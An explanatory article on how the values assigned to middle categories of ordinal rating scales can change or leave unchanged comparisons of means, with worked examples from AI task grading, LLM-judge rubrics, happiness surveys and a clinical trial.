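# How conclusions from ordinal ratings depend on the values given to the middle categories

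## What does an ordinal rating leave unset?

An ordinal scale is a set of categories with an agreed order but no agreed distances between them. Hospital patients use such scales to rate their pain, survey respondents to rate their satisfaction, referees to rate papers, and human or automatic graders to rate the answers of AI systems. To average these ratings, or to compare the averages of two groups, an analyst must first assign a number to each category. The scale determines only the order of these numbers, and only some conclusions depend on which numbers the analyst picks.

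The simplest rating scale with a middle category has three categories. Suppose a grader marks each task that an AI system attempts as failed, partly done or done. The grader follows a rubric, a written guide that describes the categories and often several separate criteria. Everyone who accepts the rubric agrees that partly done is better than failed and that done is better still, but this order doesn't determine how much better. A bridge that reaches two thirds of the way across a river is worth about as much as no bridge, while a software patch that repairs two faults out of three may be worth most of a complete repair.

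A scoring is an assignment of a number to each category. Give failed the value 0 and done the value 1, and write *m* for the value of partly done, the middle value. The mean rating is the average of these numbers over all the ratings, which comes to:

mean = (share done) + *m* × (share partly done)

Suppose failure scores 0, partial completion scores *m* and completion scores 1. A system that fails 30% of its tasks, partly completes 40% and completes 30% then has a mean score of 0.3 + 0.4*m*. The same ratings give a mean of 0.34 if *m* is 0.1, 0.50 if *m* is 0.5, and 0.66 if *m* is 0.9.

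Most analysts would report 0.50, because they use equal spacing, which places neighbouring categories the same distance apart. Three categories are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, and five are usually scored 1 to 5. *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (2025) describes it as customary for applied researchers to number the categories from 1 upwards and take the average. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers on human-computer interaction from 2024 and found that 84 of 309 pairwise comparisons of ordinal data were t-tests, which compare means. In AI evaluation, leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as if the distances between categories were known, according to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026). *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that averaging such scores assumes equal intervals,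 which may be unwarranted.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The vocabulary for this problem comes from a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the question for seven years without agreeing. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens thought the members disagreed about the meaning of "measurement", and that there are several kinds of it. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) distinguished these kinds by which changes to the numbers leave a scale as useful as before.

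An ordinal scale records only order, so any increasing function of its numbers would serve equally well. In Stevens's example, the hardness of minerals, the numbers show only which mineral is harder. The same is true of a satisfaction scale coded 1 to 5. Syiem and Velloso point out that an analyst could replace the codes with the letters A to E, or with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing information.

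An interval scale allows much less. The only permitted change has the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, which amounts to choosing a new unit and a new zero point. Temperature is the usual example. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, work it through: 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two steps are equal on both scales. The claim that 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10 does not survive the conversion, since 68 is not twice 50. (Stevens had two further types, nominal scales, whose numbers are mere labels, and ratio scales such as length, which have a true zero.)

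Suppose a patient rates their pain "eight" on an ordinal scale one day and "four" the next. Moffat (2022) argues in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that we can conclude the pain has decreased, but not that it has halved or gone down by four, because the steps on the patient's private scale might be far from even.

The distinction matters for averages because changing the unit and zero point keeps the mean in the same place relative to the categories, while other increasing functions can move it. Stevens concluded that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its intervals are unequal, but he conceded that researchers who use them often get useful results. Statisticians have disputed his restrictions ever since, including Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*.

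### Why the end values drop out

A five-category scale seems to need five numbers. For the question of which of two means is higher, it needs only three.

Take any scoring, and call the number for the lowest category *L* and the number for the highest *H*. Replace every category's number *x* by:

(*x* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

The lowest category now has the value 0 and the highest has the value 1. The same rescaling applies to every system's mean, so it multiplies the difference between two means by 1/(*H* − *L*). Because that factor is positive, the higher mean stays higher. On a scale coded 1 to 5, for instance, means of 3.4 and 3.0 become 0.6 and 0.5.

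Percentages do not carry over in this way. The first system was 13% ahead on the old codes and is 20% ahead on the new ones because the zero point of the codes is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The argument also assumes that the raters used the same scale for both systems and that the analyst applied the same scoring to both.

Kimeldorf, Sampson and Whitaker (1992), in *Min and Max Scorings for Two-Sample Ordinal Data*, fix the values of the lowest and highest categories at 0 and 1 because the statistics they study are unaffected by shifts and changes of unit. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, do the equivalent with the gaps between the values of neighbouring categories. A scale of *K* categories has *K* − 1 gaps, which must add up to 1 once the ends are 0 and 1, so choosing all but one of them determines the last.

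A scale of *K* categories leaves *K* − 2 numbers unset, which is one for three categories, three for five, and nine for a scale that runs from 0 to 10. The other two numbers fix the unit and the zero point, which are matters of convention even on an interval scale. An interval scale would supply the remaining *K* − 2, but an ordinal scale does not. Their values can differ a good deal between codings. With the ends set at 0 and 1, the codes 1 to 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while the equally legitimate codes 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 become 0, 0.025, 0.15, 0.375 and 1.

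### Which scorings are admissible

A scoring is admissible if it keeps the categories in order and meets any further limits the analyst has declared. With no declared limits, the middle value of a three-category scale can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. An analyst who has reason to think that partial work is worth at most half as much as complete work could cap the middle value at 0.5, leaving fewer scorings to consider.

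Authors differ on whether two neighbouring categories may share a value. Narens (1981) defines ordinal scales by strictly increasing transformations, which keep neighbouring values distinct. Kimeldorf and colleagues let neighbours share a value as long as the lowest and highest categories differ, and Kaiser and Lepinteur also allow gaps of zero. The looser rule suits the comparison of averages better because it includes pass/fail counting. Setting *m* to 0 treats partly done as failed, and setting it to 1 treats it as done. On a five-category scale, the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 turn the mean into the share of ratings in the top two categories. Admissible scorings therefore include shared values. The choice makes little difference, since the strict rule admits scorings arbitrarily close to these, and the two rules can give different results only where two means are exactly equal at the edge of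 the permitted range.

An analyst has to settle the order of the categories before asking about the distances between them, and official schemes do not always make that order clear. The Thai Bar Council grades exam essays on eight numbered tiers, which combine the correctness of the final answer with the quality of the reasoning. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes how the regulation converts tiers to points. Tier 3, a wrong answer with good reasoning, earns 2 to 4 points, while tier 4, a right answer with unusable reasoning, earns 0 or 1. An analyst can defend treating the tier numbers as the order of merit, but then the official points are not an admissible scoring, because they reverse tiers 3 and 4. An analyst can also defend treating the points as a reflection of what the examiners value, but then the tier numbers are in the wrong order.

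### Where unset values enter

An ordinal rating most obviously leaves the value of the middle category unset. Many AI evaluations now use an "LLM judge", a large language model that grades the output of other models. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a judging prompt with a whole-number scale from 0 to 10. The prompt defines 0 as no match and 10 as full satisfaction, but it describes every rating from 1 to 9 as "partial satisfaction", which leaves those nine values unset.

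Fuller descriptions help the grader choose a category, but they do not set the distances between categories. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, give an example rubric with a separate sentence for each score from 1 to 10. An answer gets a 5 if it mentions the key concepts but lacks depth and has notable flaws, and a 6 if it covers some key concepts with partial accuracy. They caution that the step from 5 to 6 might cross a fundamental threshold, while the step from 9 to 10 might be a small improvement to an already good answer.

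Outcomes that the scale did not provide for can also add unset values. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes GAMUT, a benchmark of factual completeness whose judge marks each requirement as met, partially met, missing or contradicted. The first three labels form an ordinary three-category scale with one unset value, that of "partially met". An answer that contradicts the requirement would mislead the reader, which is arguably worse than leaving the point out. If an analyst agrees and puts "contradicted" at the bottom, "missing" becomes a second middle category with its own unset value. If the analyst instead treats "missing" and "contradicted" as equal failures, only the value of "partially met" is unset.

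Ties, abstentions and disqualified runs raise the same kind of question. A tie clearly falls between a loss and a win, and people usually give it half a point, as in chess. For an abstention, even the order is debatable, because a confident wrong answer can do harm that "I don't know" does not. An analyst may count a disqualified run as a failure, rank it below a failure, or drop it, which reduces the total number of runs.

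Finally, an overall score built from several criteria needs a criterion weight for each, which is its share of the total. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reports on a rubric that gives written expression 50 of 100 points, while the official Korean framework behind the rubric gives expression 10 of 45.

### The usual codes are a choice

Codes such as 1 to 5 are not part of an ordinal scale, though they can look like it because they are often printed on the form. Moffat lists four ordinal scales with a set of numbers for each, and remarks that every set is one of infinitely many that someone could devise and argue for. The sets compare with equal spacing as follows, after each is rescaled so that its end values are 0 and 1.

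| Scale | Codes in Moffat | Same codes, ends at 0 and 1 | Equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a document to a search (4 categories) | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
| Referee's recommendation (6 categories) | −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.67, 0.83, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
| Professorial rank, by weekly salary in dollars (4 categories) | 700, 750, 850, 1000 | 0, 0.17, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 |
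| Frequency of drinking, in risk points (5 categories) | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |

The referee scale has no zero, so the step from weak reject to weak accept is twice as long as any other. That may be deliberate, since that step separates rejection from acceptance. The drinking scale has equally spaced codes, but its categories are not equally spaced. Code 2 stands for two to four occasions a month, and code 3 for two to three a week, or roughly nine to thirteen a month. The steps could still be equal in risk, which the points are meant to express, but establishing that would take medical evidence, not just the order of the answers.

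Salaries are different because the payroll already fixes the distances between ranks, so a university can convert ranks to dollars to calculate its average weekly pay per professor. Moffat's general rule is that converting categories to numbers is valid if there is an outside reason for each number. By that rule, equal spacing needs a reason as much as 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 does.

The possible reasons for choosing one middle value over another depend on what is being rated. Kaiser and Lepinteur study survey questions about life satisfaction, where the answers stand for an underlying state of mind. Whether the step from 6 to 7 equals the step from 7 to 8 is therefore partly a question of fact, and experiments on how people use the scale can provide evidence. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat whether one person's 6 means the same as another's as a separate question. The middle value for a partly done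 task is more often a judgement of worth. It depends on who needs the work and what for, so two users of the same AI system can reasonably choose different values.

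## When does changing a middle value reverse a comparison, and when can it not?

Two people who value partial work differently will calculate different means from the same ratings, but they may still agree about which of two systems did better. Suppose AI systems A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, with these results:

| System | Failed | Partly done | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 40 |
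| B | 30 | 40 | 30 |

A completes more tasks, and B fails fewer. With *m* as the value of partly done, the means are:

A: 0.40 + 0.10*m*

B: 0.30 + 0.40*m*

If *m* is 0.2, A leads by 0.42 to 0.38. With equal spacing, *m* is 0.5 and B leads by 0.50 to 0.45. Raising *m* increases B's score four times as much as A's, because B has four times as many partly done tasks.

### The break-even value

The break-even value is the middle value at which the two means are equal. Write *d* for a system's share of done tasks and *p* for its share of partly done tasks. Setting the two means equal and solving for *m* gives:

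break-even value = (*d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) / (*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>)

A and B tie when the middle value is 0.10 / 0.30, or 1/3. A leads below 1/3, and B leads above it. A has 10 more done tasks and B has 30 more partly done tasks, so at the tie three partly done tasks are worth one done task. Equal spacing sets the middle value at 1/2, so two partly done tasks are worth one done task and B leads.

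If the formula gives a break-even value below 0 or above 1, no admissible middle value reverses the comparison. The break-even value lies strictly between 0 and 1 only when one system has more done tasks and the other has fewer failures. If both systems have the same number of partly done tasks, the denominator is zero. Changing *m* then moves both means by the same amount, so the gap between them does not change.

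Stating limits on the middle value can also settle a comparison. An analyst who has grounds for valuing "partly done" at 0.3 or less can report that A leads at every value in that range, without choosing one.

### Splitting a mean into cut-off shares

A five-category scale has three middle values, so a single break-even number no longer covers every case. A more general method uses each category's cut-off share, which is the share of ratings in that category or higher. System A has cut-off shares of 0.50 for "at least partly done" and 0.40 for "done", and system B has 0.70 and 0.30.

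Number the categories from 1 (lowest) to *K* (highest), and give category *k* the value *v*<sub>*k*</sub>, with *v*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *v*<sub>*K*</sub> = 1. Write *S*<sub>*k*</sub> for the cut-off share at category *k*. The share of ratings in category *k* alone is *S*<sub>*k*</sub> − *S*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, where *S*<sub>*K*+1</sub> is 0 because no category lies above the highest. The mean is therefore:

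mean = *v*<sub>1</sub>(*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>2</sub>) + *v*<sub>2</sub>(*S*<sub>2</sub> − *S*<sub>3</sub>) + … + *v*<sub>*K*</sub>*S*<sub>*K*</sub>

Each cut-off share from *S*<sub>2</sub> upwards appears twice, once multiplied by *v*<sub>*k*</sub> and once by −*v*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. Collecting these terms, a step called summation by parts, leaves the gap *g*<sub>*k*</sub> = *v*<sub>*k*</sub> − *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub> in front of each share. The term with *S*<sub>1</sub> disappears because *v*<sub>1</sub> is 0:

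mean = *g*<sub>2</sub>*S*<sub>2</sub> + *g*<sub>3</sub>*S*<sub>3</sub> + … + *g*<sub>*K*</sub>*S*<sub>*K*</sub>

Now subtract one system's mean from another's. With *D*<sub>*k*</sub> for the difference between their cut-off shares at category *k*:

difference in means = *g*<sub>2</sub>*D*<sub>2</sub> + *g*<sub>3</sub>*D*<sub>3</sub> + … + *g*<sub>*K*</sub>*D*<sub>*K*</sub>

On the three-category scale, the gaps are *m* and 1 − *m*. The cut-off differences for A minus B are 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 and 0.40 − 0.30 = +0.10. The difference in means is therefore −0.20*m* + 0.10(1 − *m*), or 0.10 − 0.30*m*, which matches the original formulas.

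The gaps are never negative and add up to 1, so the difference in means is a weighted average of the cut-off differences and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. It can equal either one, because the analyst can put the whole distance between 0 and 1 at a single cut-off, which amounts to pass/fail counting. With no declared limits, A minus B ranges from −0.20 to +0.10 across scorings.

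Volfovsky, Airoldi and Rubin (2015), in *Causal inference for ordinal outcomes*, argue that an average of more than two ordinal values is not well defined. They make an exception for two categories, such as dead and alive, because the average is then a proportion. Each cut-off share is also a proportion, so people who disagree about the mean of a longer scale can still agree on every cut-off share and disagree only about how to weight them.

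### Dominance

One distribution of ratings dominates another if its cut-off shares are at least as high at every cut-off and higher at one or more. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It marks the boundary between comparisons that a change of values can reverse and comparisons that it can't:

*One system's mean is at least as high as another's under every scoring that respects the order of the categories if, and only if, its cut-off shares are at least as high at every cut-off.*

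The first half of the proof follows from the formula for the difference in means. If no cut-off difference is negative, the formula adds up products of numbers that are zero or more, so the total can't be negative.

For the second half, suppose the first system has a lower share of ratings at or above some cut-off. If every category below that cut-off has the value 0 and every other category has the value 1, the difference in means equals the difference in those shares, so the first system has the lower mean. If neighbouring categories must have different values, the first system still has the lower mean as long as the gaps between values on each side of the cut-off are small enough.

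If each category has a higher value than the one below it, the dominant system's mean is strictly higher. The two means can be equal only if some neighbouring categories share a value and the systems have equal shares of ratings above every cut-off where the values differ.

Kimeldorf and colleagues describe the theorem as well known. They state it for the correlation between group and score, which has the same sign as the difference in means.

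Neither A nor B dominates the other. Now add a system C, which fails 25 tasks, partly completes 40 and completes 35.

| System | Share at least partly done | Share done |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.35 |

C is ahead of B at both cut-offs, so it beats B whatever partial work is worth. C does not dominate A, because A has more done tasks, and their break-even value is 1/6. The full ranking is A, C, B when *m* is below 1/6; C, A, B when it is between 1/6 and 1/3; and C, B, A when it is above 1/3. Someone choosing one system on these results can reject B without settling *m*, which matters only for the choice between A and C.

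Real data sometimes show dominance on longer scales too. Kimeldorf and colleagues use a sample of juvenile court records of 152 boys and 156 girls from a county in New Mexico. The four outcomes, in order of severity, are release after counselling, one intervention by the probation department, two or more interventions, and referral to juvenile court.

| Cut-off | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| At least one intervention | 59% | 31% |
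| At least two interventions | 32% | 9% |
| Referral to juvenile court | 20% | 4% |

The boys' shares are higher at every cut-off, so their mean severity is higher whatever values the two middle outcomes take. The difference is between 0.15 and 0.27 when the least severe outcome is scored 0 and the most severe 1. This result applies only to the sampled records. A claim about all cases in the county would also need a significance test, and the test statistic varies with the scoring.

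Dominance is harder to satisfy when there are more categories. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same group must match or exceed the other at all ten cut-offs. Volfovsky and colleagues raise a similar problem with summarising a treatment by its effect at each level. The summary is easy to interpret if all the effects have the same sign, but in a given data set they may not.

The same method works when an analyst adjusts for other characteristics. Suppose a regression estimates how much unemployment changes mean life satisfaction among people of the same age and income. For such regressions, Kaiser and Lepinteur use a 2023 result from Kaiser and Vendrik. The analyst runs a separate regression for each cut-off, with a yes/no outcome for whether the answer falls above it. The coefficient for the whole scale is the sum of these yes/no coefficients, each multiplied by the gap between the values on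 either side of its cut-off. If all the yes/no coefficients have the same sign, no scoring that rises from each category to the next can reverse the sign of the overall coefficient.

### Claims about order, size, ratio and threshold

Dominance guarantees which mean is higher. Other claims about the same two systems can still change with the middle value, as the results for B and C show:

| Value of partly done | Mean of C | Mean of B | C minus B | C divided by B |
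|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 1.07 |

C's lead stays at 0.05 under every scoring because C is ahead by that much at both cut-offs. This is unusual, since a lead stays the same only when the differences at all cut-offs are equal. In the court records, for example, the boys' lead nearly doubles between one scoring and another.

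Even here, the ratio of two means depends on the middle values. It always lies between the smallest and largest ratios of the cut-off shares, which are 0.75/0.70 and 0.35/0.30 for C and B. In the court records the limits are 1.9 and 4.4, so the same records could yield a report that boys' outcomes were twice as severe as girls' or one that they were four times as severe. These ratios also require the lowest category to be a true zero. That may be reasonable for a failed task that leaves nothing of use, but release after counselling does not obviously have zero severity.

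Ratios of differences don't need a true zero, but they still depend on the gaps between categories. C's lead over A divided by C's lead over B is (0.30*m* − 0.05)/0.05, or 6*m* − 1. This ratio is 2 with equal spacing but can be anything from −1 to 5. Kaiser and Lepinteur give the general limits for ratios of regression coefficients. The ratio lies between the smallest and largest ratios found at any single cut-off, provided the coefficient in the denominator can't change sign. If it can, the denominator can pass through zero and the ratio has no limits.

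A pass mark applies to each system separately, so C's dominance over B does not determine whether either passes. A system's mean lies between its share of ratings in the highest category and its share above the lowest, which are 0.35 and 0.75 for C. If the pass mark is 0.50, C passes when *m* is at least 0.375, B passes when *m* is at least 0.5, and A passes only when partial work counts as complete. C is certain to pass only if the mark is 0.35 or lower. But a rule that requires a system to do at least as well as B compares two sets of ratings, and C meets that rule under every scoring because it dominates B.

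### When values differ within a category

So far every partly done task has had the same value. In practice, one might lack only a final check while another has barely been started. Partly done tasks could then be worth more on average for one system than for the other, even if a single grader applied the rubric consistently to both.

If a partly done task has an average value of *m*<sub>B</sub> for system B and *m*<sub>C</sub> for system C, the systems' means are 0.30 + 0.40*m*<sub>B</sub> and 0.35 + 0.40*m*<sub>C</sub>. B therefore overtakes C if *m*<sub>B</sub> exceeds *m*<sub>C</sub> by more than 0.125. For example, if *m*<sub>B</sub> is 0.6 and *m*<sub>C</sub> is 0.4, B's mean is 0.54 and C's is 0.51. C's dominance rules out a reversal only when each category has the same average value for both systems.

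In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) develop this objection for surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Each answer covers a range of happiness. In an interview with Purdue University (2019), Bond called "very happy" a very broad category that may contain differences in intensity that such studies can't measure.

Without assumptions about what happens inside the categories, a three-category survey can rank two groups only under severe conditions. The paper's empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018), lists three: no one in the happier group chooses the lowest category, no one in the other group chooses the highest, and the happier group's share in the highest category is at least as large as the other group's share in the middle category.

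The worst case for the supposedly happier group shows why these conditions are needed. In that case, its middle answers sit at the bottom edge of the middle category, its top answers sit at the bottom edge of the top category, and the other group's answers are as high as their categories allow. The first group is guaranteed to stay level or ahead only if all three conditions hold. Bond and Lang found no pair of groups that met them in any of the data they examined. Of the 59 countries in the World Values Survey, all but Malaysia had answers in every category, and Malaysia had none in the lowest.

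### How an exponential transformation reverses two means

Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by assuming a shape for the distribution of the underlying quantity. Bond and Lang examine the common assumption that happiness has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each group. In this model, respondents choose a category based on where their happiness falls relative to two boundaries that are the same for everyone.

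The underlying scale has no unit of its own, and Volfovsky and colleagues point out that an effect and another five times as large can describe the same ratings. An analyst can therefore place the two boundaries at 0 and 1. For the graded tasks, an underlying quality below 0 now means failed, and one above 1 means done. (These are boundaries between categories, unlike the category values 0 and 1 used earlier.)

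Two cut-off shares are enough to determine the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of a normal distribution. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> be the point on the standard normal curve with the share of failed tasks below it, and *z*<sub>2</sub> the point with the share of failed and partly done tasks below it. Then *σ* = 1/(*z*<sub>2</sub> − *z*<sub>1</sub>) and *μ* = −*z*<sub>1</sub>*σ*. For the three systems this gives:

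| System | Underlying mean | Underlying standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.94 |

A has a very large standard deviation because so few of its tasks fall between the two boundaries.

C still has a higher mean than B, but Bond and Lang argue that the underlying scale is itself ordinal. If happiness has only an order, replacing each person's happiness *x* by *e*<sup>*cx*</sup>, with *c* positive, keeps everyone in the same order and fits the survey answers equally well. The average of the new numbers is:

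*e*<sup>*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2</sup>

The spread now affects the mean, and its effect grows with the square of *c*. If the group with the lower original mean has the larger variance *σ*², a large enough *c* will put it ahead. If the group with the higher original mean also has the larger variance, the analyst can use −*e*<sup>−*cx*</sup> instead. This also preserves the order, but it lowers the mean of the more varied group. The ranking reverses once *c* exceeds:

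|2(*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>2</sub>) / (*σ*<sub>2</sub>² − *σ*<sub>1</sub>²)|

A reversal of this kind is always possible unless the two variances are exactly equal. In a draft of the same paper, Bond and Lang (2016) prove a more general version for any unbounded distribution with one parameter for its centre and one for its spread. Two such distributions with different spreads always cross, so neither dominates the other. Spreads estimated from large samples will almost never be identical, and failing to detect a difference with a test does not show that there is none.

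Dominance in the categories therefore does not guarantee dominance on the underlying scale, or even a higher estimated mean. A World Economic Forum article (2014) describes two groups with equal numbers of "not too happy" respondents, one of which has more "very happy" respondents. Under the normal model, that group's extra top answers partly reflect a wider spread, which also pushes its unhappiest members lower. Its estimated mean is −0.18, compared with −0.14 for the other group.

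The formula shows that a reversal is possible, but how much this matters depends on how large *c* must be. For A and B, neither of which dominates the other, *c* needs to be only about 0.07, which barely skews the numbers. For B and C, it needs to be about 14.5. Fewer than one task in a hundred billion would then be worth more than the mean, so the reversal would depend on extreme values that almost no list of 100 tasks would contain. Bond and Lang's theorem applies to both comparisons, but it is a much more serious problem for A and B.

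### Happiness findings under other distributions

Bond and Lang reconsidered nine well-known topics in happiness research. To judge how extreme a reversal was, they compared its skew with that of the United States distributions of income, where the mean lies at the 74th percentile, and wealth, where it lies at the 80th. They used these as reference points and did not claim that happiness must resemble either. The following table gives several of their results. The last column is a better guide than *c*, because the size of *c* depends on the spread of each data set.

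| Finding if happiness is normal | *c* that reverses it | Direction of skew | Amount of skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married men are happier than never-married men (Britain) | 0.32 | Right | Less than US incomes |
| Married women are happier than never-married women (Britain) | 2.69 | Left | Far more than US wealth |
| Married men with children at home are less happy than those without (Britain) | 0.74 | Left | Similar to US wealth |
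| Average happiness falls as national income rises (US) | 0.68 | Left | Less than US incomes |
| Women's happiness fell relative to men's, 1972–2006 (US) | 4.7 | Left | More than US wealth |
| People are less satisfied in years when they are disabled (Britain) | 1.41 | Right | Far more than US wealth |

Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, offered some families in poor areas a voucher that they could use only in a neighbourhood with less poverty. Among families who used one, 26.2% were very happy and 56.4% pretty happy, compared with 24.2% and 47.0% of comparable families in the control group. The movers therefore had a larger share who were very happy and a larger share who were at least pretty happy (82.6% compared with 71.2%), so no middle value for "pretty happy" can reverse the comparison.

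Under the normal model the movers also have the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.44, but the control group has the larger standard deviation, 0.79 against 0.63. A right-skewed transformation with *c* = 1.33 makes the means equal, and any larger *c* gives the control group the higher mean. The required skew is less than that of US incomes. Bond and Lang suggest that the control group could be happier on average if moving made most people happier, but a few who had been extremely happy lost something in their old neighbourhood that they could not replace.

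Estimates of relative size also changed considerably. Di Tella, MacCulloch and Oswald estimated in 2001 that a percentage point of unemployment lowers national happiness 1.7 times as much as a point of inflation. Using later data from 14 European countries, Bond and Lang obtained almost the same ratio, 1.73, under the normal model. The ratio fell to 1.00 with a mild right skew and rose to about 2.1 with a left skew. With a right skew matching that of US incomes, the estimated effect of unemployment on happiness became positive, but neither this effect nor that of inflation was statistically significant.

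In a ranking of 59 countries, Nigeria came first under a strong right skew and last under an equally strong left skew. Iraq, last under the normal model, stayed in the bottom ten throughout. The data evidently constrain some rankings more than others, even when a transformation could in principle reverse any of them. Bond and Lang found a transformation that reverses the result that disabled people are less happy, but they still say it is easy to believe that this result holds under a broad range of scales.

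The choice of *c* can also express a judgement about welfare, because a left skew gives more weight to the least happy people and a right skew gives more weight to the happiest. Unemployment probably does the most harm to people near the bottom of the scale, which would explain why it appears more harmful under a left skew.

One possible defence of averaging the codes is that ordered probit, a standard model for ordered categories, usually gives the same answer. Bond and Lang reply that the usual version of the model assumes groups differ in mean but not in variance. That assumption already implies that one group's underlying distribution dominates the other's, so the agreement is not independent evidence of dominance. They tested for equal variance wherever their data allowed and rejected it every time.

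### Evidence about answers within a category

Bond and Lang's reversals rely on differences that the category labels do not record. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2020) proposes using the time people take to answer as evidence about these differences. The method assumes that people answer more slowly when their happiness is close to the boundary between two answers, a pattern with considerable support in psychology and neuroscience. Among people who say they are happy, those who answer quickly are therefore probably further above the boundary than those who answer slowly.

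The published version, Liu and Netzer (2023), confirms this pattern in an online survey experiment. Liu and Netzer also derive conditions under which response times can reveal a difference between groups without assuming a shape for the distribution. They found support for the assumptions of the usual models on some common survey questions but not on others. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) later worked out more generally which properties of a hidden quantity response times can detect.

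Response times answer part of the objection because they can show that one group's answers lie further from a boundary, which the category shares alone can't show. But this inference depends on a stable link between response speed and distance from the boundary. A grader may take longer over a task because the file is long, for example, regardless of how close the work came to being done.

Kaiser and Lepinteur checked this more directly using a 2024 survey of British adults, in which respondents rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then marked their exact position within the category they had chosen. They regressed both sets of answers on characteristics such as age, income, unemployment and having a partner. The coefficients were nearly identical, and none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. Kaiser and Lepinteur concluded that differences within categories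 are a minor source of bias in practice.

Their result is good evidence for eleven-category scales, where each category covers a narrow range. It is weaker evidence for a three-category rubric, where "partly done" may cover everything from a first attempt to nearly finished work. The check also assumes, without testing, that a step near the top of the continuous scale represents the same change in satisfaction as a step near the bottom. Bond and Lang's exponential transformations change the relative sizes of those steps.

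For graded tasks, an analyst can do a similar check by re-grading a sample of the partly done work on a finer scale. In the comparison of B and C, the analyst would check whether B's partly done tasks are worth at least 0.125 more on average than C's. The analyst would still have to give values to the finer categories, but could test whether any reasonable choice of values produces a difference that large. The sample should also include failures if some do more harm than others. For example, a task that ends with deleted files is worse than one that ends with no result, but both get a value of 0 if they are graded only as "failed".

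## How can a result be reported for every admissible value?

A single break-even value can't summarise a comparison on a scale with more than three categories. Most ratings also come from a sample, so part of any difference may be due to chance. For such cases, Kimeldorf and colleagues proposed reporting both the smallest and the largest test result that any admissible scoring can produce.

Their method uses the ordinary *t*-test. The statistic *t* is the difference between two means divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the difference would vary by chance from sample to sample. A difference counts as significant when *t* is further from zero than a critical value, which is about 2.00 for the usual 5% level and a sample of 64 people. The analyst proceeds as follows:

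1. Compare the cut-off shares, to see whether one group dominates the other.
2. Find the scoring that gives the largest *t* and the one that gives the smallest.
3. Check whether the critical value lies between them.

If both values of *t* pass the critical value in the same direction, the difference is significant under every admissible scoring. If neither passes it in either direction, the difference is not significant under any of them. If the critical value lies between the two values, significance depends on the scoring, which Kimeldorf and colleagues call the straddling case.

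Statisticians already tried a few plausible scorings to see whether the result changed, but a few trials can miss a scoring that changes it. The full range of scorings also covers some other common tests. For example, the Cochran-Armitage trend statistic always rises and falls with *t*, and a pass/fail comparison is a *t*-test with a particular scoring.

### Finding the largest *t*

The method is easiest to follow in a small trial that Kimeldorf and colleagues took from a textbook. The trial compared two ulcer treatments, with 32 patients in each group.

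| Change in the ulcer crater | Treatment A | Treatment B | B's share of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 12 | 5 | 0.294 |
| Less than two thirds healed | 10 | 8 | 0.444 |
| At least two thirds healed | 4 | 8 | 0.667 |
| Healed | 6 | 11 | 0.647 |

B dominates A, so B has the higher mean under every scoring, but the difference may be no larger than chance would readily produce.

For a sample of fixed size, *t* rises with the correlation between a patient's treatment (0 for A, 1 for B) and the patient's score. The correlation is highest when the scores predict the treatment from the category with the smallest total squared error. If the scores could be in any order, the best prediction for each category would be B's share of its patients, shown in the last column of the table. But the last two shares fall from 0.667 to 0.647, which violates the order of the categories.

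Isotonic regression solves this problem. Among lists of numbers that never decrease, it finds the one closest to a given list, weighting each category by its number of patients. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm is a simple way to do the calculation. It merges two neighbours that are in the wrong order into a block, gives both the block's average, and repeats until nothing is out of order.

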